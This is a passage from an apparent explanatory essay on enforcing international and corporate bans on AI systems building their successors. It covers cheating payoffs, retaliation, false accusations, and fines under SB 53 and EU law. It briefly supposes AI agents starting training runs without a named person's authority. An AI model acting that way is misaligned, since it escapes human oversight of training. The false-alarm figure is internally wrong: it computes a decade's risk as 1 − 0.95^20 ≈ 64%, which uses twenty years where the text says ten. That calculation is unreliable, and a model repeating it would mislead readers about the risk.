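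The penalty is harder to arrange between countries than within one, since no court can fine the United States or China. In practice the main penalty would be that the other side also stopped keeping the ban. In the example, each country gets a benefit of 6 a year if both keep the ban. A country that cheats gets 8 a year while the other keeps the ban, and 3 a year once the other stops. A country caught after one year would have gained 2 by cheating, and would be worse off overall by the end of the next year. A country caught after five years would have gained 10, and would still be ahead three years later.

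Retaliation works even less well if the cheating country has already built an AI that gives it a lasting advantage, because the other country cannot cancel that advantage by resuming its own work. Early detection therefore matters more for a ban on AIs building their successors than for bans on the other powers.

False alarms could destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping. If each country had a 5% chance every year of facing a false accusation, the chance of at least one in a decade would be

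1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The incident channel between the United States and China could help verify a ban if the two governments agreed to use it to explain suspicious training runs as well as report accidents.

Companies face a similar temptation, but a government can fine them. Suppose a company could gain $100 million by letting agents start training runs without a named person's authority, in breach of a national ban. If the ban carried the highest fine under California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, a company that expected to be fined once would profit even if it were certain to be caught. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, so a 7% chance of being caught would make the breach unprofitable.

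Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, wants to use penalties like these now. In *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, a news agency report on cash.ch, he says that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the American government could already enforce European law and the laws against hacking. He thinks the threat of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, would soon end irresponsible behaviour. That is plausible for hacking, which is already illegal, but it would not work for an unapproved copy that harms nobody, because no law yet forbids making one.
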